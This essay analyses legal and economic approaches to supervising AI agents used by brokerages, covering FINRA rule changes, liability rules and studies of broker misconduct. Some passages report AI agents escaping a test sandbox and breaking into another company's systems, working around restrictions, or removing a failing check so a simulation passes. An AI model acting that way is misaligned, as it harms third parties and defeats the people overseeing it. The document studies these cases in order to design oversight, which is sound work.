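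Testing an agent before deployment would work well against consistent errors. If an agent's instructions lead it to leave out a fund's fees, a test will reveal the problem before any customer sees it, whereas a registered principal approving messages one at a time might take a while to notice the pattern. Testing helps less with rare errors, because a model can pass its tests and still mislead a customer whose question the testers didn't think of. Rule 2210 applies to each communication, so the firm would still have violated it.

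In *Matt Collins Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, Collins asks how FINRA will decide whether a sample was adequate when a firm keeps every communication but reviews only some of them. Someone may have to read a communication to put it in the right risk category, which would defeat the purpose of sampling. Collins wants FINRA to publish examples, including some for AI-generated communications.

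If a firm reads 300 randomly chosen messages from an agent and finds nothing wrong, it can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all the messages are bad. Out of ten thousand messages, that still allows for nearly a hundred bad ones. FINRA would have to say whether this is good enough for a given kind of message, and the standard should presumably differ between appointment reminders and investment recommendations.

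*Jaime Arroyave Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* is the most critical of the supportive comments. Arroyave, who used to run compliance technology at a broker-dealer, objects that FINRA relies on the phrase "reasonably designed" without defining a baseline. Firms acting in good faith could build very different systems and learn which one FINRA prefers only when it brings a case. This complaint about hindsight is familiar, but it has more force here than it did for branch managers because there are no decided cases about AI agents. Arroyave suggests worked examples and protection for firms that carefully vet and monitor the vendors who capture their messages for review.

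Arroyave also points out that FINRA says much more about AI that writes communications than about AI that reviews them. An AI reviewer becomes part of a firm's supervisory system. Arroyave would have firms record which model version assessed each communication, track how often the reviewer misses problems or raises false alarms, and name a person accountable for it. This is probably the best suggestion in the letters. Somebody may eventually complain about the messages a bad writing tool produces, but when a reviewing tool misses problems, the firm's records wrongly suggest that the communications were fine.

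In the letter, Arroyave also argues, less convincingly, that people must decide ambiguous cases because language models can't reliably understand slang such as "we killed that trade". The letter includes no test results, and current models easily understand phrases like this one. Stronger reasons for human review are accountability and the risk that a writing model and a reviewing model might make the same errors.

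FINRA has time to respond to all this. It is reviewing the comments and plans to file the new Rule 2210 with the SEC in the second quarter of 2027, according to the agenda it published on October 12, 2026. The SEC's review could then last into late 2027 or early 2028. Until then, firms must still have registered principals approve retail communications, including those written by AI.

The guidance on AI tools is a separate project. FINRA held a roundtable on AI in September 2026 and is still gathering input, with a timetable of "Q4 2026 and following". It is also considering broader changes to its supervision rules, particularly for branch offices, which could begin in early 2027. The guidance would be a good place to answer Collins and Arroyave. FINRA could also use it to address a legal problem that Notice 26-14 does not.

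### The missing "other person"

Suppose a conversational agent at a brokerage falsely tells 40 customers that a bond fund cannot lose money, and several of them invest because of it. Nobody instructed the agent to say this, and nobody at the firm knew it had.

If a human representative had done this, the SEC could have considered a failure-to-supervise charge under Section 15(b)(4)(E) of the Exchange Act, which requires a violation by "another person". Section 3(a)(9) defines a person as a natural person, a company, or a government or one of its parts, and an AI agent is none of these. FINRA officials don't think of agents as people either. Ruppert writes that "we're clearly not referring to people", although he was introducing the topic rather than interpreting the statute.

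The SEC could argue that software doing a salesperson's job should count, but little in the text would support that argument. The rest of the scheme is also written for someone who can receive notice, defend themselves at a hearing, and suffer from a suspension or a bar.

The gap also protects individual managers, because Section 15(b)(6) applies the same failure-to-supervise ground to them. If the tip that George Kolar mishandled at Dean Witter had been about an AI agent, the SEC would have struggled to charge him, even if he had done nothing about it. Even if a brokerage assigned a human manager to every agent, the statute would not make that manager answerable for what the agent did.

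Regulators have three possible ways around this.

**One option is to treat an employee as the supervised person.** Someone at the brokerage chose the agent, wrote its instructions and connected it to customers. If that employee committed a violation, the firm and the employee's manager could be liable for failure to supervise. This approach works when a person misuses an agent, for example by telling it to hide a fund's risks, or tampers with a model, as happened at Two Sigma.

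This approach works badly when everyone was honest. In the bond fund example, the employee may have written sensible instructions and tested them, and the agent made the false claim anyway. At most the employee was careless, and carelessness is often not enough for a securities violation. The SEC's staff had this problem in the Penson case, where the compliance officer had only been negligent. It may also be unclear which employee was responsible. A marketing manager might write the instructions, an engineer might grant access to customer records, and the vendor might update the model a week before the false message. Regulators under pressure to find a "person" could choose an employee simply because that employee was named on the form.

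FINRA could charge the brokerage with having a bad supervisory system. A Rule 3110 case doesn't require an underlying violation, so FINRA wouldn't need a person who committed one. It could bring the charge because nobody tested what the agent said about risk, or because nobody read any of its messages.

The wording of Rule 3110 doesn't fit AI agents perfectly. The rule calls for a system to supervise "the activities of each associated person", and an AI agent isn't an associated person. But it also requires written procedures for a firm's types of business, and selling bond funds is a type of business whether people or software do it. FINRA takes the broader view, citing Rule 3110 among the rules that apply when firms use generative AI. A firm could contest this, but it would have to argue that it may stop supervising sales once it automates its sales force.

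Rule 3110 can also apply to individuals if the firm has given them supervisory duties. If a brokerage names a manager for each agent and specifies in its written procedures what that manager must check, FINRA has someone to question when the checks don't happen. The rule currently requires a named supervisor for each registered representative but not for each agent. A firm could therefore leave an agent without a clear supervisor and argue that its system was reasonable overall. FINRA could discourage this in its guidance by telling firms to assign each agent to a registered principal.

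**A regulator can treat the agent's act as the firm's own.** It then doesn't have to decide what kind of thing the agent is. A brokerage is usually a company, so it is a person under the Exchange Act and can commit violations itself. FINRA already takes this approach to communications, and repeats in Notice 26-14 that firms are responsible for them whether a human or AI technology generated them. The misleading message about the bond fund is therefore the firm's message, and the firm has broken Rule 2210.

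This is the simplest of the three for rules that forbid an outcome, like a misleading statement, but it is harder for violations that depend on a state of mind. The main federal rule against securities fraud requires intent or recklessness, and if no human knew about the false claim, it is hard to say that the firm intended it. The SEC could try to show that the firm was reckless in how it set up or monitored the agent. That would make the quality of supervision relevant again, but the SEC would have to prove a much worse failure than unreasonable supervision.

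If the act is treated as the firm's own, the firm also loses the statutory defense. It can't escape a charge of making a misleading statement by showing that it tested the agent thoroughly and sampled its messages every day. At most, the regulator might consider those precautions when deciding whether to bring a case or how large a penalty to seek. Brokerages are thus already subject to something close to per-act liability for AI agents' communications, alongside the duty to supervise.

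For FINRA's members, Rule 3110 and the firm's responsibility for its own acts probably cover most of what the statute misses. The SEC has fewer options when an agent causes harm that isn't a violation by the firm, or when the person most at fault is a manager who ignored warnings about the agent. FINRA guidance can't fix that, but Congress could by extending the failure-to-supervise provision to automated systems under a firm's control. Congress would also have to decide whether the defense for good supervision should cover those systems.

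## Is a duty to supervise better than liability for every harmful act?

A deployer that must pay for every harm its agents cause already has a reason to supervise them. If that reason were always strong enough, a separate duty to supervise would add little except paperwork, and a defense for good supervision would only shift losses to victims. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when liability gives a strong enough reason to supervise. They mostly had car accidents and dishonest employees in mind, but most of the math is the same for software.

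Economists call liability for every harmful act strict liability, because the injurer pays no matter how careful it was. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, treats vicarious liability as a form of strict liability. A duty to supervise is closer to negligence, under which an injurer pays only if it took less care than the law requires.

### The case for paying for every harm

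Suppose a firm spends x on precautions each time it gives an agent a task. An accident happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises, and causes harm h. The expected cost to everyone is x + p(x)h. Under strict liability the firm bears all of this cost, so it chooses the level of care that minimizes it. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) shows that a negligence rule leads to the same level of care if courts set the standard correctly. Under that rule, the firm always pays x but pays for the harm only if it falls short of the standard.

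But the two rules have different effects on how often the firm uses its agents. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) makes this argument with drivers and pedestrians. Under a negligence rule, a careful driver who hits someone owes nothing, and so decides how far to drive without counting the danger to pedestrians. Under strict liability, the driver makes a trip only when it is worth more than the expected payments to people who might be injured. The same applies to businesses. If taxi drivers don't pay for the accidents that remain when they drive carefully, fares are too low and people take too many taxis.

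A deployer that is liable only for failing to supervise is like the careful driver. If its agents make an extra thousand sales calls, it pays only for the required oversight, even if a few of those calls will mislead someone. Liability for every harmful act adds the expected harm to the cost of each call, so the firm may make fewer calls or limit its agents to safer work.

This argument is weaker when the victims are customers who understand the risk. In Shavell's example, diners who know how likely a restaurant is to give them food poisoning weigh that risk along with the price when deciding whether to eat there. But few bank customers know how often their bank's AI agent gives wrong answers, and a stranger whose personal data an agent leaks never agreed to take that risk.

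Per-act liability is also easier for courts to apply. Under strict liability, a court needs to determine only how much harm the injurer caused. Under negligence, it must also determine how much care was worth taking and how much the injurer took. Shavell adds that the negligence standard can't include precautions the court can't observe. For example, a court can see that a manager opened 200 transcripts of an agent's conversations, but not how attentively the manager read them. Under per-act liability, the court doesn't need to know this, because the firm pays for any harmful act the manager misses.

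Mistakes by courts can also lead firms to take too much care. If a firm isn't sure how a court will judge its oversight, some extra monitoring costs little compared with a wrong finding of negligence. The brokerage industry's complaint about hindsight therefore has an economic basis. A deployer worried about an unpredictable standard might keep people checking work that its agents already do more accurately than those people can.

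Strict liability for AI agents faces a legal obstacle in the US, where courts generally reserve it for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Using agents is quickly becoming common. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts should drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon. His point about drivers supports this, since an activity that thousands of firms engage in can leave far more uncompensated harm than a rare one. Vicarious liability has never been restricted to uncommon activities, because nearly every business has employees.

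### When looking for harm costs the firm more

The economic case for a supervisory duty comes mainly from Arlen and Kraakman's *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997). They point out that monitoring reduces a firm's liability by preventing some wrongs, but increases it by producing evidence of the wrongs that still happen. If the second effect is larger, a firm that is liable for every wrong saves money by not monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman call this a perverse effect of strict liability.

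One of their examples is a brokerage that records its brokers' phone calls. The recordings discourage fraud, but investigators can obtain them and use them against the firm. Something similar happened to the investment firm Princeton Newport. The government used the firm's trading records to identify possible illegal trading by an employee, then found evidence against the firm in its documents and taped calls.

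A hypothetical deployer's unmonitored agents cause 100 harms a year, each costing the victim $20,000. Victims trace 20 percent of the harms to the deployer. Monitoring would cost $500,000 a year and cut the harms to 50, but the records it creates would let victims trace 60 percent of those harms.

Monitoring reduces the total cost to society from $2.0 million, all of it harm, to $1.5 million, made up of $1.0 million in harm and $0.5 million for the monitoring. But under per-act liability, monitoring raises the firm's own costs from $0.4 million for 20 traced harms to $1.1 million, made up of $0.6 million for 30 traced harms and $0.5 million for the monitoring. If the firm cares only about its own costs, it won't monitor its agents.

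The perverse effect accounts for $0.4 million of this $0.7 million difference, because monitoring makes 20 more harms traceable. The other $0.3 million is there because the firm doesn't pay for most of the harm that monitoring prevents. Even if victims could still trace only 20 percent of harms after monitoring began, the firm would pay $0.7 million with monitoring and $0.4 million without it.

Raising damages alone would give the firm more reason not to monitor. If courts awarded $100,000 for every traced harm, the firm would pay $2.0 million without monitoring and $3.5 million with it. No fixed amount per harm would give the firm a reason to monitor, because monitoring increases the number of harms it has to pay for.

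Higher damages can get the firm to monitor if monitoring prevents enough harm. If monitoring cut the number of harms from 100 to 20, victims would trace only 12 of the remaining 20, and the firm would monitor once damages exceeded $62,500 per traced harm. But the firm would then pay at least $750,000 for harms that cost its victims $400,000, which would discourage it from using agents even where they do more good than harm.

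The firm also has a reason to conceal harm that has already happened. Suppose it learns from a log that an agent misled a customer, who hasn't noticed. Telling the customer costs the firm $20,000. If the customer has a 20 percent chance of finding out anyway, saying nothing costs $4,000 on average. To make disclosure cheaper, the law would have to make the firm pay more than $100,000 for each concealed harm that came to light.

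These problems mostly disappear when harm is obvious. A company will notice if an agent deletes its customer database. If victims could trace every harm whether or not the firm monitored, the firm in the example would pay $2.0 million without monitoring and $1.5 million with it, so it would monitor even without a legal duty. Arlen and Kraakman accept ordinary strict liability where the government can easily detect misconduct. Their argument for a duty is strongest for harms that victims may never discover, such as a misleading answer about a fee.

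### Restoring the incentive

One solution is to divide damages by the chance that a victim can trace the harm. Shavell's general rule is that if injurers pay for only a fraction q of the harms they ought to pay for, damages should be 1/q times the harm. In the example, an unmonitored firm would pay $100,000 for each of its 20 traced harms, or $2.0 million. A monitored firm would pay about $33,300 for each of its 30 traced harms, or $1.0 million, plus $0.5 million for monitoring. The firm's costs would equal society's costs, and it would monitor because doing so saves it $0.5 million.

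This solution depends on courts using a different probability for each firm that a harm will be traced. A court would need to estimate how many harms remain untraced and how much the firm's monitoring improved the odds of tracing them. That is easier than deciding how much monitoring is ideal, but it loses some of the simplicity that made per-act liability attractive. Arlen and Kraakman knew of no legal system that adjusted penalties continuously in this way.

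Another approach is to stop victims and regulators from using a firm's monitoring records against it. By the end of 1996, at least 18 US states had given companies some such protection for environmental audits. In the example, outsiders would still trace 20 percent of harms by other means, so damages of $100,000 per traced harm would make the firm monitor. But 40 of the 50 remaining victims would get nothing, even if the firm's logs showed what had happened to them. Arlen and Kraakman also doubt that firms would trust the authorities to ignore what they had learned.

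A pure supervisory duty avoids the perverse effect. The firm pays nothing for harms but faces a fine if an inspector finds that it isn't monitoring. If the chance of inspection is 20 percent each year, the fine must exceed $2.5 million to make monitoring worthwhile, because 20 percent of $2.5 million is the $0.5 million the firm saves by not monitoring.

If the firm must also pay ordinary damages for traced harms, not monitoring saves it $0.7 million, so the fine must exceed $3.5 million, or seven times the cost of monitoring. With a 50 percent chance of inspection, a fine above $1.4 million would be enough. If inspectors wrongly failed half the firms that did monitor properly, the fine would have to exceed $7.0 million at the original 20 percent chance of inspection.

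The table compares the rules, using a fine of $3 million for the pure duty and $4 million for the duty combined with damages.

| Rule | Firm's expected cost without monitoring | Firm's expected cost with monitoring | Does the firm monitor? | Harm to victims who get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-act liability, ordinary damages | $0.4m | $1.1m | No | $1.6m |
| Per-act liability, damages divided by the chance of tracing | $2.0m | $1.5m | Yes | $0.4m |
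| Pure supervisory duty | $0.6m | $0.5m | Yes | $1.0m |
| Supervisory duty plus ordinary damages | $1.2m | $1.1m | Yes | $0.4m |

Victims as a group do better under the pure duty than under ordinary per-act liability. Under the duty, they bear all of the remaining $1.0 million in harm, which looks unfair because the firm profits from the agents that hurt them. Under per-act liability, they bear $1.6 million, because the firm doesn't monitor its agents and victims who can't find out who harmed them can't use their right to compensation.

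The rules also differ in whether they discourage firms from running agents that do more harm than good. Suppose the agents earn the firm $1.2 million a year before any of these costs. Even with monitoring, their total cost is $1.5 million, so they aren't worth running. Under the pure duty, the firm runs them because it pays only $0.5 million for monitoring. Under the duty plus ordinary damages, it pays $1.1 million and still makes a small profit. It stops running them only if damages also account for untraced harms.

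Arlen and Kraakman therefore recommend a combination they call composite liability. A firm pays for its agents' wrongs even if it monitored them well, but pays much more if it didn't. In the example, a court could charge about $33,300 per traced harm to a firm that monitored properly and $100,000 to one that didn't. The court would have to decide whether each firm had monitored properly, but it could use the same two amounts for many similar firms.

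Broker-dealers already face a rough combination of the two approaches, because customers can bring claims for harm and regulators can sanction poor supervision. Customers usually recover only their own losses, not losses that others never discovered, so the sanctions for poor supervision have to deter more of the misconduct.

Reducing penalties for good supervision can also reward companies whose supervision only looks good. Coffee (2022) criticizes the "extraordinarily generous" credit that companies receive at sentencing for compliance plans that have failed. The composite rule works only if whoever sets the penalty can tell real monitoring from a manual that nobody follows.

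### Matching the rule to the precaution

Arlen and Kraakman also distinguish between precautions that make wrongdoing harder and precautions that make it easier to detect. A deployer can make harm harder to cause by capping how much money an agent can pay out, and easier to detect by keeping and reviewing transcripts. Many tools do some of both.

Per-act liability is usually the better way to encourage caps and access limits. These measures don't create evidence against the firm, so liability doesn't discourage firms from adopting them, and a firm knows far more than a court about which limits suit its business. Per-act liability also gives firms a reason to look for subtler causes of harm, which a written duty could never list in full. Arlen and Kraakman give the example of pay schemes that reward short-term profit and so encourage employees to break the law. A deployer can create the same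 problem by telling an agent to close complaints as quickly as possible.

A duty to supervise is usually better than liability for every harmful act at getting firms to log, review, investigate and report, provided that courts can check whether they did. Arlen and Kraakman expect courts to judge equipment such as tape recorders more accurately than human effort. Supervision of AI agents should be easier to judge, because software can do much of the monitoring and record what it examined.

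One of their arguments for a duty applies better to people than to AI agents. Under strict liability, a firm can announce that it will monitor its employees and then save money by not doing it. Employees expect this, so the announcement doesn't deter them. If the law penalizes the firm for failing to monitor, employees have more reason to believe that it will. But *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) points out that an AI agent has no job or professional standing to lose. Monitoring an agent helps mainly because someone can stop or fix it, which works whether or not the agent expects to be monitored.

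### Harm without intent

Many laws punish an act only if someone intended it or knew what they were doing, and intent or knowledge is hard to show for the brokerage agent that made false claims about a bond fund. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that today's AI agents don't have intentions the way people do. Laws that depend on intent could therefore let firms escape liability by using agents in place of employees.

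Ayres and Balkin propose two remedies. Where necessary, courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Courts would also ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program acted reasonably in cases where the law would require recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human. A firm shouldn't owe less care because it replaced a person with an agent. If the agent does a job that carries a fiduciary duty (a duty to put the client's interests first), the firm has to meet the same high standard as a human in that job.

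Ayres and Balkin defend this by examining why the law sometimes protects people who cause harm unintentionally. To win a defamation case in the US, a public figure must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Otherwise, people might be too afraid of lawsuits to say valuable things. A program doesn't feel this fear, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection. But the company that runs the program might withdraw a useful service to avoid lawsuits. That risk calls for care in setting the standard of care, but doesn't justify requiring proof of intent that nobody had.

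Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose that courts examine the agent's conduct more closely. They cite experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed their own strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when the law should, for a particular purpose, treat an agent's conduct as intentional. Courts could then distinguish an agent that made a mistake from one that repeatedly worked around its restrictions. Litigants would also have to argue about the inner workings of a particular agent in each case, possibly after the vendor had replaced the model.

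A supervisory duty makes these arguments unnecessary because it concerns the choices of people at the deployer. DeBardeleben describes a July 2026 incident in which an agent escaped its test environment during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent took roughly 17,600 actions over several days without a human directing each one. But OpenAI had told it to pursue advanced hacking, made it less likely to refuse such tasks, and relied on containment that failed. A regulator could judge whether those decisions were reasonable without asking whether the agent intended to break in.

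Not having to prove an agent's intent is an advantage only over per-act liability that requires intent. A rule that makes a deployer pay for any damage its agents cause doesn't require it either. A supervisory duty modeled on Section 15(b)(4)(E) could still require proof of intent, since it depends on an underlying violation that may itself require it. FINRA's Rule 3110 is a better model because it doesn't require an underlying violation.

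A more radical idea would make AI agents legal persons that can be liable themselves. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that this is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all been legal persons, but they have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace. An AI agent can act without any such person. Making the agent a legal person wouldn't provide one, but requiring the deployer to name a supervisor would.

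### Who should pay for an agent's acts?

Some proposals apply the existing law on employers to deployers. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) describe how a deployer could be liable for negligent selection if it chose an unsuitable agent without proper checks, and for negligent supervision if it failed to monitor its agent. They suggest that negligent supervision would often cover an agent that hands part of its work to other agents. Vicarious liability could apply even if the deployer had been careful. They think negligence with possible vicarious liability may become the better fit as agents grow more autonomous and come to resemble a service more than a product.

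If courts copied employment law's test for independent contractors, deployers could also reduce their liability by controlling their AI agents less. Employers are generally not vicariously liable for independent contractors, and courts decide who is a contractor partly by how much control the employer exercises. In-house lawyers at brokerages already have a similar incentive to stay uninvolved. Courts could avoid giving deployers this incentive by treating every agent a firm deploys as if it were an employee.

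Other scholars cited by Gabison and Xian favor strict product liability for the companies that supply agents, arguing that users can't easily find or fix an agent's defects. This argument is persuasive when the fault lies in the model, as when an agent invents facts in every deployment, but less so when a deployer gives a sound agent bad instructions or access to accounts it doesn't need. Suppliers can't foresee every use. Gabison and Xian also expect the parties to divide much of the risk by contract once the law is clear about who is liable by default.

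Ayres and Balkin divide responsibility according to what each party did. Developers would have duties to choose training material carefully, test the model, filter harmful output and update the system as new problems appear. Users would have to take reasonable care in how they use the model and whether they pass on its output. This division is sensible but still depends mainly on reasonable care, so a victim would get nothing if everyone had behaved reasonably.

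A company sued for negligence could also argue that it couldn't have foreseen the strange sequence of steps that led its agent to injure someone. Per-act liability would make this excuse irrelevant. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, argues that accepting the excuse would put responsibility in the wrong place. It would be especially odd to accept it in supervision cases, because unpredictable behavior is one of the main reasons to supervise an agent.

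### Acting before the harm

DeBardeleben worries that liability comes too late. An agent on a scientific computing system, told to get a failed simulation to finish, might loosen the accuracy settings or remove the check that revealed the problem. Unlike a human scientist, the agent wouldn't risk its career by doing this, and a lawsuit against its deployer won't stop it at that moment. DeBardeleben writes that liability arrives "mainly as a postmortem fact" unless the deployer turns it into controls that limit or review the agent's actions in advance.

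Supporters of per-act liability can reply that the prospect of paying for harm makes firms build those controls, and DeBardeleben agrees that it can make firms more careful. But this reply assumes that firms know what could go wrong, and Knight Capital didn't.

The reply also assumes that the firm can pay. Shavell gives the example of a firm with $100,000 in assets and a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million in harm. The firm can lose only a tenth of the harm it might cause, so liability gives it much too little reason to be careful. A small company can now run agents that handle far more money than the company is worth. Arlen and Kraakman suggest that in such cases the government may need to inspect a firm's monitoring regularly, without waiting for harm to occur. Small firms can't pay huge fines either, so inspections would have to be frequent enough for modest fines to deter them.

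Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations for choosing between liability after harm and rules beforehand: whether firms or the authorities know more about the risk, whether firms can pay for the harm, whether they would face a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. Deployers usually know more about their own operations than a regulator does, which favors liability. Liability is also cheaper to administer when harm is rare, because nobody has to inspect the firms that cause none. The case for a duty to supervise is stronger when victims can't trace the harm to a deployer or the deployer can't pay for it.

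Advance rules could also apply to the agents themselves. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. An agent that refused to mislead a customer would prevent the harm directly, whatever liability its deployer expected. The deployer would still need to check that the agent did refuse.

The most serious objection to relying on a duty to supervise is that the required supervision might not work. Kolt (2025) warns in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual ways of controlling people who act for others (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) might fail with agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret. If so, a deployer could pass every inspection while its agents kept causing harm. If it were liable only for failing to supervise, it would owe the victims nothing and have little reason to find a better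 method.

Deployers should therefore remain liable for the harm their agents cause, even when they supervise them well. A supervisory duty adds fairly little where harm is easy to trace and the deployer can pay for it. The duty is worth imposing mainly for harms that would otherwise stay hidden and for firms that couldn't pay for the damage. Even then, the penalties for breaching it should be large enough that a firm never saves money by not looking for harm.

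## Has supervision reduced misconduct by brokers?

Nobody seems to have measured directly whether the legal duty to supervise reduces misconduct. Almost every US brokerage has been under some form of the duty since the 1960s, so researchers have no similar group of brokerages without it. They have compared advisers, branches, supervisors and regulators within the system. Their results suggest that who supervises a branch affects misconduct, and that outside oversight does too. They provide much less evidence about how much the law contributes to good supervision.

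### How common is misconduct?

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) followed about 1.2 million people registered with FINRA between 2005 and 2015. It used BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database of brokers' records, and counted six types of entry as misconduct, including customer disputes that ended in a settlement or award, final regulatory actions, and departures after allegations. About 7 percent of advisers had at least one misconduct entry, and about 0.6 percent received a new one in a given year. The median settlement was $40,000.

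Some advisers offended repeatedly. Among currently registered advisers with a misconduct record, 27 percent had more than one entry, while Egan and colleagues would expect about 2 percent if misconduct occurred at random. Advisers with a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to offend in a given year, even after adjusting for differences between firms, counties and years. A supervisor could therefore learn a lot about an applicant's risk from their public record before hiring them.

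The share of advisers with a record of misconduct varied widely between firms. It was almost one in five at Oppenheimer & Co. and about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. Misconduct was about 40 percent more common at firms where an owner or executive had a record of it.

Most firms reacted to misconduct. In the year after their misconduct, 48 percent of offenders left their firm, compared with 19 percent of other advisers. Offenders were more likely to leave if the damages were large. But 44 percent of those who left found another job in the industry within a year, often at a firm that employed more advisers with misconduct records. Overall, 52 percent of offenders stayed at their firm, 21 percent moved to another, and 27 percent left the industry.

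These figures include only misconduct that someone noticed and reported, so a firm that supervises carefully may catch more of it and look worse than a careless competitor. Misconduct also varied with a firm's customers and was more common at firms serving ordinary households. The records are therefore a poor way to rank firms' supervision. They are better evidence of a weakness in the whole system, because firms kept hiring people who had left other firms after misconduct. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialize in misconduct and attract customers who don't check records. Such firms have little reason to supervise well unless a regulator makes them.

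### Do individual supervisors make a difference?

*Supervisor Informal Authority and Employee Financial Misconduct* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) provides the evidence closest to the question. It covers 137,122 people qualified to supervise at about 71,000 branches between 2007 and 2017. Over half of them changed firms, which made it possible to separate a supervisor's influence from a firm's. If misconduct is high wherever a particular supervisor works, the supervisor is a more likely explanation than any one employer.

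One statistical model explained about 34 percent of the variation in broker misconduct between branches. Differences between supervisors accounted for 16 percentage points and differences between firms for 7, so supervisors explained about 2.3 times as much of the variation as firms did. This ratio stayed above 2 for supervisors who had to move because their branch closed, but fell to about 1 when the model allowed each firm's influence to change from year to year.

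A model with a separate term for every supervisor will explain some variation by chance. Kowaleski and colleagues tested for this by randomly dropping half the supervisors, and the average ratio was still about 2. They also applied the model to the number of employees at each branch, which head offices control more tightly, and found that firms mattered more than supervisors.

The effect looks smaller in a simpler comparison. Some branches hired a supervisor whose previous branch had an above-average misconduct rate, and others hired one from a branch with a lower rate. Over the next two years, the change in misconduct differed between the two groups by 0.1 percentage points, a tenth of the average annual rate of 1 percent. This difference is probably a better guide to the effect of replacing one supervisor than the ratio of 2.3, which measures relative importance rather than how much misconduct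 a good supervisor prevents.

Supervisors seem to affect misconduct partly through hiring and partly through how they treat past offenders. Differences between supervisors explained over six times as much of the variation in the hiring and departure of people with misconduct records as differences between firms did. An employee's past misconduct was less than a third as strong a predictor of new misconduct when the analysis controlled for who supervised them.

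Training may also help. In 2010 the Series 66, a licensing exam that many supervisors take, was changed to cover less about ethics and industry rules. Within the same firm and year, branches had less misconduct if their supervisor had passed the older version. This is some of the best evidence that an external requirement can improve supervision, although the exam is only a small part of what the rules require.

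The published version, *The effect of supervisors on employee misconduct* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2024), adds that supervisors' influence declined after firms made major improvements to their internal controls. Better systems apparently leave less to the branch manager's judgment. That fits FINRA's emphasis on a firm-wide system, but it doesn't show that misconduct declined.

Coworkers influence each other too. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2015) examined 483 mergers between advisory firms from 1999 to 2011. In a merger, some branches combine and others don't, so advisers from the same firm get different new colleagues. Those whose new colleagues had an above-average rate of past fraud were 38 percent more likely to commit fraud in the next three years. Fraud here includes most substantiated customer complaints, such as those about unsuitable recommendations.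 About 1.8 percent of advisers in the merged firms had a complaint that counted as fraud in the three years after a merger.

Dimmock and colleagues checked whether dishonest supervisors were behind this, but adding the supervisors' own fraud records to the model barely changed the result. This is consistent with the finding that supervisors matter, because an honest supervisor can still be careless. If misconduct spreads, catching one offender early may also protect the customers of that person's coworkers, and a firm that finds one bad adviser has a reason to look at the whole branch.

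Branch inspections are central to FINRA's system, but there is very little evidence on whether they work. SIFMA's *Industry Experience With Remote Branch Inspections* (2023), a survey of 28 firms by the industry's trade association, quotes a preliminary FINRA review that found no significant departures from pre-pandemic examination results. This is mildly reassuring about inspecting branches remotely, by video and shared documents. It can't show that remote or in-person inspections prevent misconduct, since both might miss the same things.

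### What happens when outside oversight changes?

In 2012, most investment advisers managing between $25 million and $100 million moved from SEC to state oversight, but the rules they had to follow did not change. Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar (2019), in *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?*, compared these firms with others, managing up to $1 billion, that remained under the SEC. From 2009 to 2014, annual complaint rates at the transferred firms rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points relative to the others, or 30 to 40 percent of the average rate.

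Weaker oversight is a more convincing explanation for the rise in complaints than state regulators being better at encouraging customers to complain. Complaints rose most in states whose regulators had the fewest resources, and at firms farther from the regulator. Charoenwong and colleagues warn that the size of the effect is only suggestive, because the reform may also have changed how well the SEC supervised the firms it kept.

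The study covers investment advisers and a change in their regulator, so it doesn't isolate the effect of supervision inside firms. But it is a warning for anyone who wants to copy the duty, because the same legal standard seems to have protected customers less when the agency enforcing it had less money and staff.

FINRA has also tried to make firms more careful about which brokers they employ. In 2018 it proposed that firms consult it before hiring brokers with serious records, such as two or more customer awards or settlements of at least $15,000 within five years. In 2019 it proposed that firms employing many such brokers might have to set money aside for customers' claims. It adopted both rules in 2021.

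Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2025), in *Regulatory leakage among financial advisors*, identified 4,062 brokers whom the rules targeted, about 0.6 percent of the total, and compared them with colleagues at the same firm, in the same county and year. Targeted brokers who also held insurance licenses were already more likely than their colleagues to give up their FINRA registration each year, and after 2018 that gap widened by about 2 percentage points. Targeted brokers without an insurance license were no more likely to leave than before.

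At the end of the study, 98 percent of the targeted brokers who left were registered to sell insurance. Most could sell annuities, which are often close substitutes for the investments they had sold as brokers. In Texas, where Honigsberg and colleagues could get usable complaint data, insurance sellers with a misconduct record were more than twelve times as likely as average to offend in a given year.

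The rules clearly changed who worked at brokerages and may have protected their customers. But many of the riskiest people moved to an industry where, according to Honigsberg and colleagues, companies have little or no responsibility for their agents. A duty that covers AI agents in only one industry could likewise push the riskiest uses into another.

Insurance sellers would be the obvious comparison group for brokers, since they sell similar products and their firms are not under the same pressure to supervise. But most states refused to give Honigsberg and colleagues data on misconduct by insurance sellers, and the few that agreed sent records too sparse to use.

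### Do firms just produce paperwork?

Krawiec (2003), a law professor, argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* that internal compliance programs often serve mainly to make a firm look compliant. If courts and regulators reward a firm for having a program but can't easily tell whether it works, the firm will buy the cheapest one that looks convincing. Such a program deters too little misconduct, and its cost falls on the firm's customers.

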